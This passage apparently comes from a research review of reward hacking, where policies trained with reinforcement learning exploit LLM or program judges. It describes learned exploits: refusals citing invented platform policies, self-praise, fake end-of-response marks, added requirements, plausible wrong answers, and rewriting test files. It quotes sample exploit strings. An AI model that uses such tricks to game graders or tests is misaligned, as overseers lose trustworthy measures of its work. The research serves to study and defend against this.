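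Liu and colleagues tested this directly, using the same gold judge as in their KL experiment, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges, using about 164,000 of the gold judge's scores for responses to a wide range of instructions. Some learned to give only a score, while others also learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and then went through a round of GRPO, which mainly fixed badly formatted output.

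The policies were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Each trained with GRPO against one small judge for up to 1,200 steps, while the gold judge scored checkpoints on 1,000 held-out instructions. The reward was the judge's expected score,

s = Σ x·p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the judge gives to the score x. If a phrase moves 10% of the judge's probability from a score of 6 to a score of 9, the reward rises by 0.3, even though 6 may remain the most likely score. A policy can therefore earn something for each small step toward an exploit.

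Every policy trained against a score-only judge ended up severely reward hacking. Most reached the maximum reward of 9 from the judge they trained against, while their scores from the gold judge rose and then fell. With larger judges, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and fell later.

The policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also reached nearly the maximum score, but their gold scores kept rising. A judge's agreement with the gold judge before training poorly predicted which of these results would follow. The table gives this agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

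| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Gold scores by the end of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning trained by GRPO alone | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning trained by GRPO alone | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | High |

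The 4B judge with copied reasoning agreed with the gold judge slightly less than the 14B score-only judge did, yet policies trained against it scored far higher. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which studies creative writing, likewise distinguishes agreement on a fixed set of human-written stories from agreement on a policy's changing output.

### Refusals that cite an invented policy

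When Liu and colleagues read the responses, they found that the policy had learned to refuse, despite high gold scores that would normally indicate improvement.

In the main example, the user asks for an essay of at least 350 words on habits to change in order to become successful. The Llama policy, after 1,100 training steps against the 4B reasoning judge, replies that "platform policy" forbids it to write text. It then prints a line marking the end of the response, followed by a note that the refusal was correct, clear and helpful. Next it lists the supposed platform policy, which bans essays, texts of 350 words and questions about which habits to change. The rest of the output repeats that the request breaks the rules. The Llama policy used this strategy consistently in the 100 examples that the researchers checked.

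GPT-OSS-120B gave the refusal a 9. In its reasoning, it treated the invented policy as real, concluded that refusing was therefore correct, and noted that there was no adversarial content. The judging prompt included an instruction to look for such content because models trained in preliminary experiments had also written text designed to raise their scores. The researchers then rewrote the prompt to target the invented-policy strategy and added more rules to the system prompt, but these changes did not work.

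Both the training judge and the gold check failed here. The run looked like the best in the study based on the scores alone.

Copying the gold judge's reasoning may have caused this. A small judge that learns to reason as GPT-OSS-120B does could also learn to accept an invented policy as real, and a model trained to exploit the small judge could then exploit the gold judge in the same way. Judges that developed their own reasoning through GRPO would have different faults, so exploiting them would not earn high scores from the gold judge. Liu and colleagues instead emphasize the value of detailed supervision for training a judge. Both explanations fit the scores, but if the first is right, a high gold score partly measures how faithfully the small judge reproduced the large one's mistakes.

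The timing suggests the strategy was hard to find. Gold scores improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then quickly. By step 700 the policy had generated at least 700,000 responses, more than nine times as many as in one of Lyu and colleagues' runs. If Liu and colleagues had stopped at step 500, they would probably have reported modest gains that looked genuine.

### Success with a judge that played no part in training

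The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which a judge, here GPT-4.1, compares each response with one from a fixed baseline model. On 250 creative-writing prompts, the Llama policy scored 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, higher than the 85.2% scored by the much stronger Gemini 2.5. On 500 harder prompts, many about software and mathematics, it scored 39.1% against o3-mini.

GPT-4.1 supplied no rewards, so this is evidence that an exploit learned against one judge can transfer to another with a different prompt and scoring method. It doesn't show that a policy trained against GPT-4.1 would find the same exploit, or find it as quickly. GPT-4.1 and the gold judge both come from OpenAI and may share some training, which would make transfer between them easier than transfer to an unrelated model.

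The result also depends on the policy. The two Qwen policies scored differently on Arena-Hard-V2, and Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between the starting models.

They also tried a judge that compares two responses. Each response's reward was the share of the policy's other responses to the same prompt that it beat. An exploit that every response contains earns nothing extra, so training can keep favoring stronger versions of it after scores on a fixed scale would have reached the maximum.

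The Llama policy trained against an 8B pairwise reasoning judge learned to redefine the task. Its responses contained false end-of-text marks, repeated self-praise, and new requirements presented as part of the user's request. The policy's response met these requirements, but the rival response was written without knowledge of them and did not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the requirements as the user's own and mark the rival down. The policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3. Without the benchmark's correction for length and formatting, it scored 99.2% and 97.2%.

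### Is the invented policy a rediscovery?

Much of this strategy resembles attacks that researchers had already written. The invented policy works like the fake system messages on Huang and colleagues' list, and the closing praise is a planted verdict. The false end-of-response line is an old way to make a judge read the rest as something other than the response. All of these rely on the judge giving text inside the response an authority that only text outside it should have. On this reading, the trained policy rediscovered that weakness and at least two known families of attack, and combined the attacks.

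The main evidence against rediscovery is the refusal. A hand-crafted system message tells the judge to approve whatever came before it, whereas the policy wrote a new argument for each prompt that refusing was correct. Judges that companies have trained to respect safety rules may be especially vulnerable to such arguments, which is a different weakness from mistaking a response for an instruction. The judging prompt also warned against adversarial text, which should have made the hand-crafted exploits less effective but did not stop the refusals. A filter built from the hand-crafted strings would not have caught them either.

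Grading the refusal and the invented policy separately would help decide between the readings. If a polite refusal with no invented policy already scored well, the judge's tendency to reward refusals would explain most of the score. If adding the policy text raised the score of any bad response, the older weakness would explain more. For now, training seems to have rediscovered a known weakness but exploited it with a new strategy, since a developer who had tested every exploit family on the list would still not have expected refusals.

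The example also shows how a policy could arrive at something like a fake system message without writing the whole notice by chance. Chat models often refuse requests and cite rules when they do. Training could start from an ordinary refusal, then add a rule, then a longer one, with each addition earning slightly more reward.

### Rubrics

Many developers try to make open-ended judging more reliable by splitting it into small questions. A rubric lists weighted criteria for one prompt, such as "mentions the maximum daily dose". The judge marks each one as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets.

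*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and scientific questions against two such judges. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited 10.3% of the criteria on the untrained policy's medical responses and 19.8% on its science responses. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, wrongly credited 4.8% and 5.5%. As the gold check, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses with the same rubrics.

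To measure what the policy was learning, the researchers compared checkpoints 25 steps apart and looked only at criteria that the training judge had started to credit between the two. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members reject. If the judge newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and all three panel members reject 40 of them, the rate is 40%.

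With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science, with no upward trend. On medical questions with the weak judge, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters behaved much like the smaller one.

The rate can rise even if exploitation isn't getting worse. Suppose that between two checkpoints the policy actually satisfies 60 new criteria and the judge wrongly credits another 40. If the policy later satisfies only 20 new criteria while the wrong credits stay at 40, the rate climbs from 40% to 67%. The rewards are stronger evidence. GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising after the panel's had leveled off, so wrong credits must have been accumulating. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak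 judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

The researchers collected 53,447 wrong credits and had GPT-5.4 describe why each occurred. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion asked for several things and the response supplied only some of them. In another 34.6%, the judge credited something that the response implied or left out. In the remaining 29.4%, the response was on the right topic, or mentioned a related idea, but did not make the required claim.

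Lists of hand-crafted exploits contain nothing like these errors. The errors need no strange text; a response that names two of three required symptoms, for example, is an ordinary incomplete answer. The mix of errors hardly changed during training and was nearly the same for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many. The policy seems to have triggered more of the mistakes that the judge was already making on its responses. However, the categories are broad enough to hide new exploits, and each configuration ran only once.

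### When the judge applies the rubric correctly

A different problem remained even with a stronger judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare responses to medical questions from before and after training with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its responses were longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. A plausible reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature, while only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content.

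Attacking the judge would not have revealed this, since the judge was mostly applying its instructions correctly. A person reading the rubric might have guessed that the policy would learn to include everything, but that guess would be about the rubric's incentives and would not belong on a list of strings that fool judges.

Policies trained with rubrics also learn to address the grader. Mahmoud and colleagues cite He and colleagues, who saw models add artifacts and long evaluations of their own work to fool the judge, and added criteria against this. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), models trained directly on a self-verification signal put stray tokens into their stories. One sample is interrupted mid-sentence by a short run of underscores and symbols. This looks like a mild form of the gibberish that Huang and colleagues' policy learned, but one sample can't establish that the symbols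 raised the score.

### Wrong answers that look right

Some judges have to assess factual answers without a reference, seeing only the question and the response. Researchers can still check these answers exactly against gold labels, because each answer is either right or wrong.

Zhou studied a setup in which one model both answers GSM8K problems and judges the answers. The model then trains on pairs of accepted and rejected answers with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the accepted answer in each pair more likely. The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B for two rounds. The model had to answer in a fixed format with no room for reasoning, which kept its accuracy low.

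The share of answers the judge passed rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while true accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. When the reward was based on matching the correct answer instead of on the judge's verdict, the pass rate stayed level and accuracy rose slightly, so rewarding the judge's verdicts caused the inflation.

Much of the gap between pass rate and accuracy existed before training. If a is the true accuracy and FNR the share of right answers that the judge rejects, then

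gap = (1 − a)·FPR − a·FNR.

The untrained model had an accuracy of 0.209, an FPR of 0.651 and a gap of 0.51. Two rounds of training raised the FPR to about 0.9 and the gap to 0.735. The formula implies that the gap cannot exceed 1 − a, where a is accuracy, so the gap must be small for a policy that solves most problems. When Zhou let the models reason before answering, accuracy was between 76% and 88% and the gap after training was at most 0.125.

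The new errors were cleanly laid-out answers with faulty arithmetic, not master keys. Wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than before. The new errors also partly transferred to judges that had no role in training. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 48% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 57% after, and Gemma-3-12B accepted 76% before and 92% after.

Zhou contrasts these errors with the surface attacks of Zhao and colleagues, and the underlying weaknesses seem to differ. Zhao and colleagues suspect that their judges paid too little attention to the response, whereas the judge in this experiment relied on it too heavily. It accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when its prompt asked it to recompute the solution while it could see the answer, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. The policy therefore found something that the crafted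 lists do not contain at any level of match, though only by writing more of the plausible mistakes it was already making.

The evidence is mixed on whether stronger judges resist this kind of pressure. In *RLSR* (2025), policies quickly learned to get small judges to accept wrong answers by using deceptive formatting and misleading calculations, but GPT-4o resisted under various prompts. However, Qwen3-14B accepted 77% of the wrong answers from Zhou's trained policy, up from 57%, and GPT-4.1 was fooled by the invented usage policies.

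### Which of a judge's errors spread

A judge of open-ended quality makes many kinds of error at once, and a policy learns some better than others. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) separated these errors in 814 training runs, in which policies answered short factual questions or replied "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and always 0.5 for "I don't know".

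Exploiting a judge's errors on individual answers hardly carries over to new questions. Training against a lenient judge led the policy to repeat particular wrong answers, but only about 9% of the effect remained on new questions. In another test, the reward program accepted 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a formula with no meaningful pattern. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers on the training questions and 35% to 36% on new ones, as expected by chance.

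Graders' errors about form did spread. A grader that rewarded long answers made answers to new questions longer in all eight runs. One LLM judge, OLMo-2-13B, led a Llama policy to answer in full sentences, which made its answers about twice as long. The change was partly an improvement, since the policy now got right a third of the answers it used to get wrong on that dataset.

Judge errors spread furthest when they affected a whole kind of question. The 750 training questions included 12 that asked for the capital of a former state and that the policy answered correctly before training. A strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of those 12 correct answers. After training, the policy was tested on new questions and refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, though it still named present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused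 capitals right.

The Llama policies were also stricter than their own judges, refusing between 62% and 95% of the former-state capitals that those judges would have accepted. This fits the account by Li and colleagues, in which training amplifies errors that many prompts share but not isolated ones. It also extends that account to unfair rejections, which were the shared error here. Attacks on fixed judges would miss this error because they test only for false acceptances.

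### How a penalty can change the exploit

Refusals also appear in *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), which trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from retrieved passages, rewarding sentences that the passages supported. Copying sentences from the passages is a safe way to earn this reward, and even before training, answers that copied more received higher rewards.

A penalty for copying cut the copy rate to 11.8%, but 67.4% of the answers became vacuous and the policy declined 64.5% of the questions. A KL penalty held copying at its starting level, but answers became shorter and emptier and refusals increased. This is better evidence than the penalty experiments described earlier that a KL penalty can change which exploit a policy learns. The change was also in the direction that theory predicts, toward the brief answers and refusals that the starting model already writes. However, the reward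 here checked whether answers were supported, so an LLM judge of overall quality might push the policy toward different behavior.

### Learned and crafted exploits by type

| Type | Crafted | Learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surface features | Lone symbols, reasoning openers | Longer answers (Mahmoud and colleagues; Yue and Vance), deceptive formatting (*RLSR*) |
| False claims of quality | "As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct" | Praise of the response within the response (Liu and colleagues) |
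| Instructions to the grader | Fake system messages, optimized instructions | Invented usage policies, added requirements (Liu and colleagues) |
| Strategies with no crafted counterpart | None | Partly met criteria (Mahmoud and colleagues), plausible wrong answers (Zhou) |

Trained policies match hand-crafted exploits most closely in making false claims of quality. Researchers wrote such claims for their attacks, and policies learned to write them when judges gave numerical scores, compared responses in pairs or, in work by He and colleagues, applied rubrics. The same claim can follow any response, so training on one prompt reinforces it on all the others.

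The lists of hand-crafted exploits include surface features, but mostly not the ones that policies learned to exploit. A judge of essays is unlikely to accept a lone "{", and policies gained far more from length, which researchers had already documented as a bias of judges. Testing for known biases would have predicted more of what these policies learned than testing for master keys.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, policies wrote instructions to the grader in a form that suited the prompt and the method of comparison better than a fixed string would have. This is the closest the crafted attacks come to predicting something surprising, because before these experiments one could reasonably have dismissed such instructions as tricks for outside attackers.

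The last row is probably incomplete, because researchers can list only the exploits they recognized. Liu and colleagues report mainly scores for the runs against score-only judges, so those policies may have learned familiar exploits, new ones or both. Partial answers and plausible mistakes are also much harder to notice than an empty response. Mahmoud and colleagues needed three of the strongest available models to find such responses, and Zhou needed the correct answers.

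## Experiments with seeded loopholes: can the learned exploit be predicted?

In nearly all the training runs described so far, researchers identified the exploit afterwards. Checking a forecast against such runs is slow, because many of them produce no exploit. To make exploitation more common, Lyu and colleagues taught the starting policy to write known exploits at chosen rates and left the judges' natural flaws unchanged. They could then calculate each pattern's exposure before training and see which pattern the policy exploited first.

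### Planting exploits in the starting policy

The researchers first used a short round of supervised fine-tuning to train the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to reproduce 2,000 example responses. These were the model's own correct answers, some of which had been replaced with exploits. Each of the 14 exploit families used one fixed string, such as "{" or "Thought process:", except gibberish, which used a new random string in every example.

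They randomly divided the families into three groups and gave each group a different dose, meaning the share of examples that each family's string replaced. They rotated the doses across three random seeds in a Latin square, so that every family received every dose once.

| Group | One of its strings | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five families | "C'est correct" | 1.2% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
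| Five families | "Final Decision: Yes" five times | 0.3% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| Four families | "{" | 4.0% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

The rotation separates propensity from the false-positive rate (FPR). Without it, the strings that judges accept most often might also be the ones the policy writes most often, and the experiment could not show which of the two mattered.

Lyu and colleagues then estimated propensity by sampling 4,000 responses from each fine-tuned policy on each set of problems. They measured each string's FPR by having each judge grade it on Huang and colleagues' 471 problems.

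The experiments used seven judges, all reference-based. The four core judges were Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, xVerify-0.5B-I, the judge that Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned, and the untuned model they had built it from. xVerify-0.5B-I accepted no string on more than 0.4% of problems. The other three judges, General-Verifier, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, served only to test whether the findings carried over to new judges.

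The untrained policy had solved each problem in the hard training set in one or two of eight attempts, and each problem in the easy set in five to seven. Training against each core judge on both sets with all three seeds took 24 runs. Another nine runs used the held-out judges on hard problems, and three control runs used a policy fine-tuned on the same examples with no exploits among them. Each of these 36 main runs lasted 300 steps.

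Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 separate problems twice. Lyu and colleagues measured the share of these 200 responses that belonged to a given family, were wrong and still passed the judge. If that share was at least five percentage points above its starting level at two consecutive checks, they counted an exploitation event and dated it to the first of the two.

### Which exploit came first

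Policies exploited their judges in 12 of the 33 seeded main runs. In all 12, the first pattern they exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is the product of FPR and propensity. That pattern also had the highest FPR in six of these runs and the highest propensity in two. In five runs it had neither, so only the product identified it.

These 12 runs are less independent than the number suggests, since they started from only three fine-tuned policies.

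Another test is whether the scores predict if a policy will exploit a pattern at all. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen exploited pattern has a higher score than a randomly chosen unexploited one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the 24 core runs, the AUROC was 0.974 for exposure, 0.937 for FPR alone and 0.847 for propensity alone.

By this measure, testing crafted exploits on a fixed judge predicts the learned exploit nearly as well as exposure does. But seeding helped the test, because the policy had learned to write all 14 patterns, at doses that differed by a factor of about 13 at most. Without seeding, the rates at which a policy writes system notices and unsupported claims of correctness could differ by far more, and FPR alone would then probably predict less well.

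Exploitation tended to occur with the judges that were more accurate on ordinary responses. Using low accuracy to predict exploitation gave an AUROC of 0.379, which is worse than chance.

The time to an event also depended on exposure. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 rewarded responses per step had an event. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the time to an event, from about 140 steps at an exposure of 2 to about 70 at an exposure of 4 on the researchers' fitted line.

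Every event occurred on hard problems. Among the 12 pairs of core runs that differed only in difficulty, seven had an event in the hard run. Some patterns did not spread on easy problems despite exposures as high as 9.4. This fits the earlier GRPO calculation, in which a rewarded exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. The ratio would remain above two without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the effect of difficulty is probably not specific to GRPO's formula.

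However, the two sets also came from different mixtures of sources. Difficulty is the likelier cause, but Lyu and colleagues did not isolate it by training on hard and easy problems from the same source.

The evidence on dose is weaker. Among the 112 combinations of core run and pattern at each dose, there were no events at 0.3%, two at 1.2% and seven at 4.0%. The trend is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056), partly because all nine events came from only four families. Consistent with this trend, none of the three control runs had an event, while all three seeded runs with the same judge and problems did.

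With the held-out judges, policies learned an exploit in five of nine runs. Exposure correctly identified the first exploit learned in all five, and FPR alone did so in three. An exposure threshold of 1.92, taken from the core runs, correctly classified eight of the nine runs by whether the policy learned an exploit. The exception was a General-Verifier run that reached an exposure of 2.74, but whose policy learned no exploit.

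### Forecasts recorded before training

Before starting ten further runs, Lyu and colleagues committed to predictions of which exploit would emerge and in what range of steps. Four of these runs repeated core runs but added a rule that rejected one pattern, as a developer might to patch a known loophole. They chose runs in which exposure and FPR favored different exploits once the rule was added. Exposure predicted the correct exploit in three of the four runs, and FPR in none.

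Exposure predicted a fake system notice, but the policy learned a claim of authority ("After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct"), which ranked third by exposure. The judge accepted the fake notice on 30% of problems, but it also accepted 26% of the starting policy's responses overall, so writing the notice was hardly better than trying to solve the problem, and the notice never spread.

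In two of the four runs, the rule blocked the pattern the policy had exploited first. The policy learned another pattern instead, only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

An obvious objection to the main experiment is that exploits made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. In the remaining six runs, the researchers addressed this by planting only two patterns per run, which together replaced 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure ranked the two patterns differently from either FPR or propensity. The table gives results for the first of two seeds, with the two patterns' values in the same order throughout. An "empty proof" is a claim such as "Correct. This can be proven by applying the following theorems" with nothing after it.

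| Judge | Planted patterns | Propensity | FPR | Exposure | First exploit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority; empty proof | 2.1%; 0.6% | 61%; 90% | 3.3; 1.4 | Claim of authority, step 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{"; "Thought process:" | 2.5%; 0.7% | 69%; 86% | 4.3; 1.5 | "{", step 40 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Empty proof; system notice | 1.4%; 1.9% | 90%; 30% | 3.2; 1.4 | Empty proof, step 60 |

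The second seed had the same first exploits, at steps 50, 40 and 50. Exposure therefore predicted the first exploit correctly in all six runs. FPR alone would have predicted the wrong one in the four runs of the first two rows, and propensity alone would have done so in the two runs of the third.

All six events fell within the predicted ranges, but the ranges were wide. For the first row, the predicted step was 82, with a range of 44 to 153. Every event came earlier than its central prediction, at 62% to 73% of the predicted number of steps. The fit from the main runs seems to predict events too late for policies with fewer planted exploits, possibly because fewer patterns were competing.

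These six runs cover only clear-cut cases. Lyu and colleagues trained a starting policy only if its highest exposure was at least 1.3 times the next. In the runs, the leading pattern's exposure was 2.3 to 3.8 times the other planted pattern's. When two patterns have similar exposures, which one the policy learns first may depend on chance.

### When a second exploit takes over

Exposure at the start poorly predicted which exploit a run ended with. In four of the two-pattern runs, the pattern with the lower exposure had the higher FPR. In three of these, the lower-exposure pattern had its own event 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first exploit, respectively, and had replaced it by step 300. In the fourth, the policy had stopped writing the lower-exposure pattern, so the first exploit remained.

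Ranking by FPR would thus have been wrong about the first exploit in all four runs but right about the final one in three.

### Why one vulnerable judge escaped exploitation

The seeded runs also help explain why Huang and colleagues' policy exploited their fine-tuned judge but not the untuned model it came from.

Lyu and colleagues reproduced this order with a different policy. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three seeds and the untuned judge in only one. Each seed used the same starting policy for both judges, so the difference must come from the judges or from chance. The untuned judge accepted "{" far less often than the fine-tuned judge did, and it accepted "Thought process:" on 37% of problems, compared with 61% for the fine-tuned judge. The untuned judge's highest exposure passed 1.92 only in the seed where the policy exploited it.

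So the untuned judge was vulnerable to strings that the policy had to write fairly often before training could reinforce them. In the seed where the event occurred, "Thought process:" had the 4% dose, which probably explains the higher exposure.

An average over many crafted strings can also mislead. The two judges looked similar on average in Huang and colleagues' tests of lone symbols, but they differed widely on "{", the symbol that the policy learned.

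We can still only infer that this explanation applies to the original runs, because no one has measured how often Huang and colleagues' starting policy wrote "{".

### Why no exploit appeared without seeding

Without seeding, only 19 of the 174,760 responses that Lyu and colleagues sampled from the policy belonged to any family, and no unseeded run had an event. In a run against the fine-tuned judge, the policy wrote five such responses out of 76,800. An exposure below 0.03 would imply a wait of about 11,000 steps, nearly 40 times the length of the run, if the fitted line held that far outside the measured range.

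This finding is as important as the successful predictions because it suggests that a long list of crafted exploits may pose little danger to an ordinary policy in a short run. But it comes from only four unseeded runs, with one starting model and two judges. Seeing no exploitation in four runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 53%, so the low exposure is better evidence than the absence of exploitation.

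Other policies collapsed without seeding, including those of Zhao and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and Li, Wu and Liu. No study has tested the differences between these set-ups one at a time, so the following explanations are inferences.

Policy size alone does not explain much. Zhao and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both used policies with 7 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion here, but Li, Wu and Liu's 0.5-billion-parameter policy collapsed more often than their 7-billion-parameter one.

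Run length could explain the late exploitation that Huang and colleagues saw, but not the early collapses in Li, Wu and Liu's runs. Some of those collapses may have been training failures anyway.

Batch size probably matters less than differences in exposure would imply. Huang and colleagues' batches were 32 times larger, which makes a first encounter with a rare exploit much more likely. But training normally averages over the responses in an update, so each rewarded exploit has a smaller effect in a larger batch, unless the program splits the batch into several updates. The same exposure threshold should therefore not be used for runs with different batch sizes.

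The starting model is a more promising explanation. Lyu and colleagues began with a model trained to follow instructions and, in the control runs, fine-tuned it on its own finished, correct answers. Both steps should make stray symbols and abandoned solutions rarer. Huang and colleagues began with a base model, which has not had such training and may write odd output more often.

The choice of problems could also have kept exploitation down. The hard set includes only problems that the policy had solved at least once in eight attempts. A typical training set also contains many problems that the policy never solves, and on those even a modest FPR favors an exploit.

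Finally, some judges have wider loopholes than others. Zhao and colleagues' judge accepted many kinds of symbols and openers, so their policy could have started from any of them. Lyu and colleagues checked their set-up with a similarly permissive judge, built to accept every answer outside a box. Exploitation began at step 150, after about 300 accepted responses.

Of these explanations, the starting model and the width of the loophole seem the most likely. Both are easy to test. Researchers could sample several hundred thousand responses from the starting policies that later collapsed and count the exploits.

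The experiment's main limitation is its list of 14 families. An exploit outside the list could not count as an event, so the results show that exposure can rank known candidates, but not that it can reveal an unknown one. The problems all had whole-number answers, and training used no KL penalty. In theory, such a penalty should favor patterns the starting policy already writes. The paper is a preprint, and no other team has replicated it yet.

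### Flaws planted in a rubric judge

Planting flaws in the judge allows the same kind of test on open-ended tasks. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL in which two copies of Qwen3.5-27B grade each response. One scores it against a rubric. The other looks for a single feature and returns b = 1 if it finds it and b = 0 if not. The policy's reward is

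reward = rubric score + 0.5·b.

The researchers use the rubric score as the gold check, so they can see exactly how much of the reward comes from the planted flaw. The score is more a reference point than a measure of true quality, because the judge that assigns it has natural biases.

The experiments used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on two datasets, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for medical questions. The planted feature was a set of words, a blessing phrase, praise of the response itself, or a particular layout. Policies exploited the flaw in six of the eight combinations of dataset and feature.

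Wang and colleagues related the timing of exploitation to an odds ratio measured over the first 60 steps, before any exploitation occurred. This ratio is the odds that a good response contains the feature, divided by the odds that a poor response does. If 20% of good responses and 10% of poor ones contain it, the ratio is 0.25/0.11, or about 2.3. They dated the onset to the step when the feature was common among high-scoring responses and the reward had moved away from the rubric score.

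| Dataset | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Onset step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each dataset, exploitation started later when the odds ratio was lower. A plausible reason is that ordinary learning spreads features found in good responses and suppresses those found in poor ones before the bonus has much effect. Initial exposure would not capture this, since two features that start out equally common can change in opposite directions as the policy improves. The pattern rests on six runs, so it is only suggestive.

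Self-praise is the closest of these features to a hand-crafted exploit, and it took longest to emerge on both datasets. If the runs had stopped after 300 steps, as Lyu and colleagues' runs did, both self-praise runs would have appeared free of the exploit. On HealthBench, the policy that learned to praise itself eventually scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 after training without the planted flaw and 42.8 before any training.

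The two combinations without exploitation were blessing phrases on VerInstruct and layout on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy rarely produced these features on those tasks and might have needed more training steps. If so, the judge would have reliably rewarded the features, but the policy produced them too rarely to learn the exploit in the steps it had.

The layout also spread slowly once the policy had found it. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the required layout in 66% of attempts and each of the other features in at least 95%. In the VerInstruct run, the layout's share of high-scoring responses took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. A larger reward may not make an exploit spread much faster if the policy has trouble producing it.

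### Loopholes in programs

Several related experiments assign rewards with a program instead of an LLM judge, so they provide evidence about how policies find loopholes but not about which strings fool a judge.

In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the policy has to combine given numbers to reach a target. It can edit both its solution file and the file with the test that decides its reward, so it can solve the problem, change the target or rewrite the test. A separate check, which does not affect training, shows whether the solution is right.

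Only two of eight models learned to cheat when trained this way directly. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the other models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which cheated in about 1.2% of them without being prompted to. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96% of test problems. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, the model's cheating rate stayed near zero throughout.

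Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated, even after fine-tuning on the same data. The share of exploits in a training set is therefore not a reliable substitute for sampling the trained policy.

The examples may also have determined which exploit the policy learned. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated almost entirely by rewriting the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the two models that learned to cheat without examples, always changed the target instead. The models differ in size, so seeding may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, in any seeded experiment, including that of Lyu and colleagues, a policy taught a set of exploits may learn one of those when it would have found something else without the examples.

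*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) planted false positives in a rule-based checker for arithmetic. The harm depended mainly on how often the starting policy already produced the trigger and how well the trigger matched correct behavior. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell to 0.6% when the checker accepted the word "python", compared with 85.6% with a correct checker, and leveled off at 64.3% when it accepted the opener "Certainly". A trigger that worked only half the time did not spread, because it brought too little reward compared with solving the problem, much like the fake system notice in the masked run.

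Egashira and colleagues also show why an overall error rate can mislead. One version of the checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one on either side. Another accepted wrong answers on only one side, which halved the range and lowered the initial false positive rate. The one-sided version still did more harm, because it gave the policy a consistent direction in which to err.

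Lyu and colleagues report that in CATCH, a testbed of coding tasks with built-in loopholes, a model's initial propensity to cheat and the difficulty of earning rewards honestly both affect when cheating emerges.

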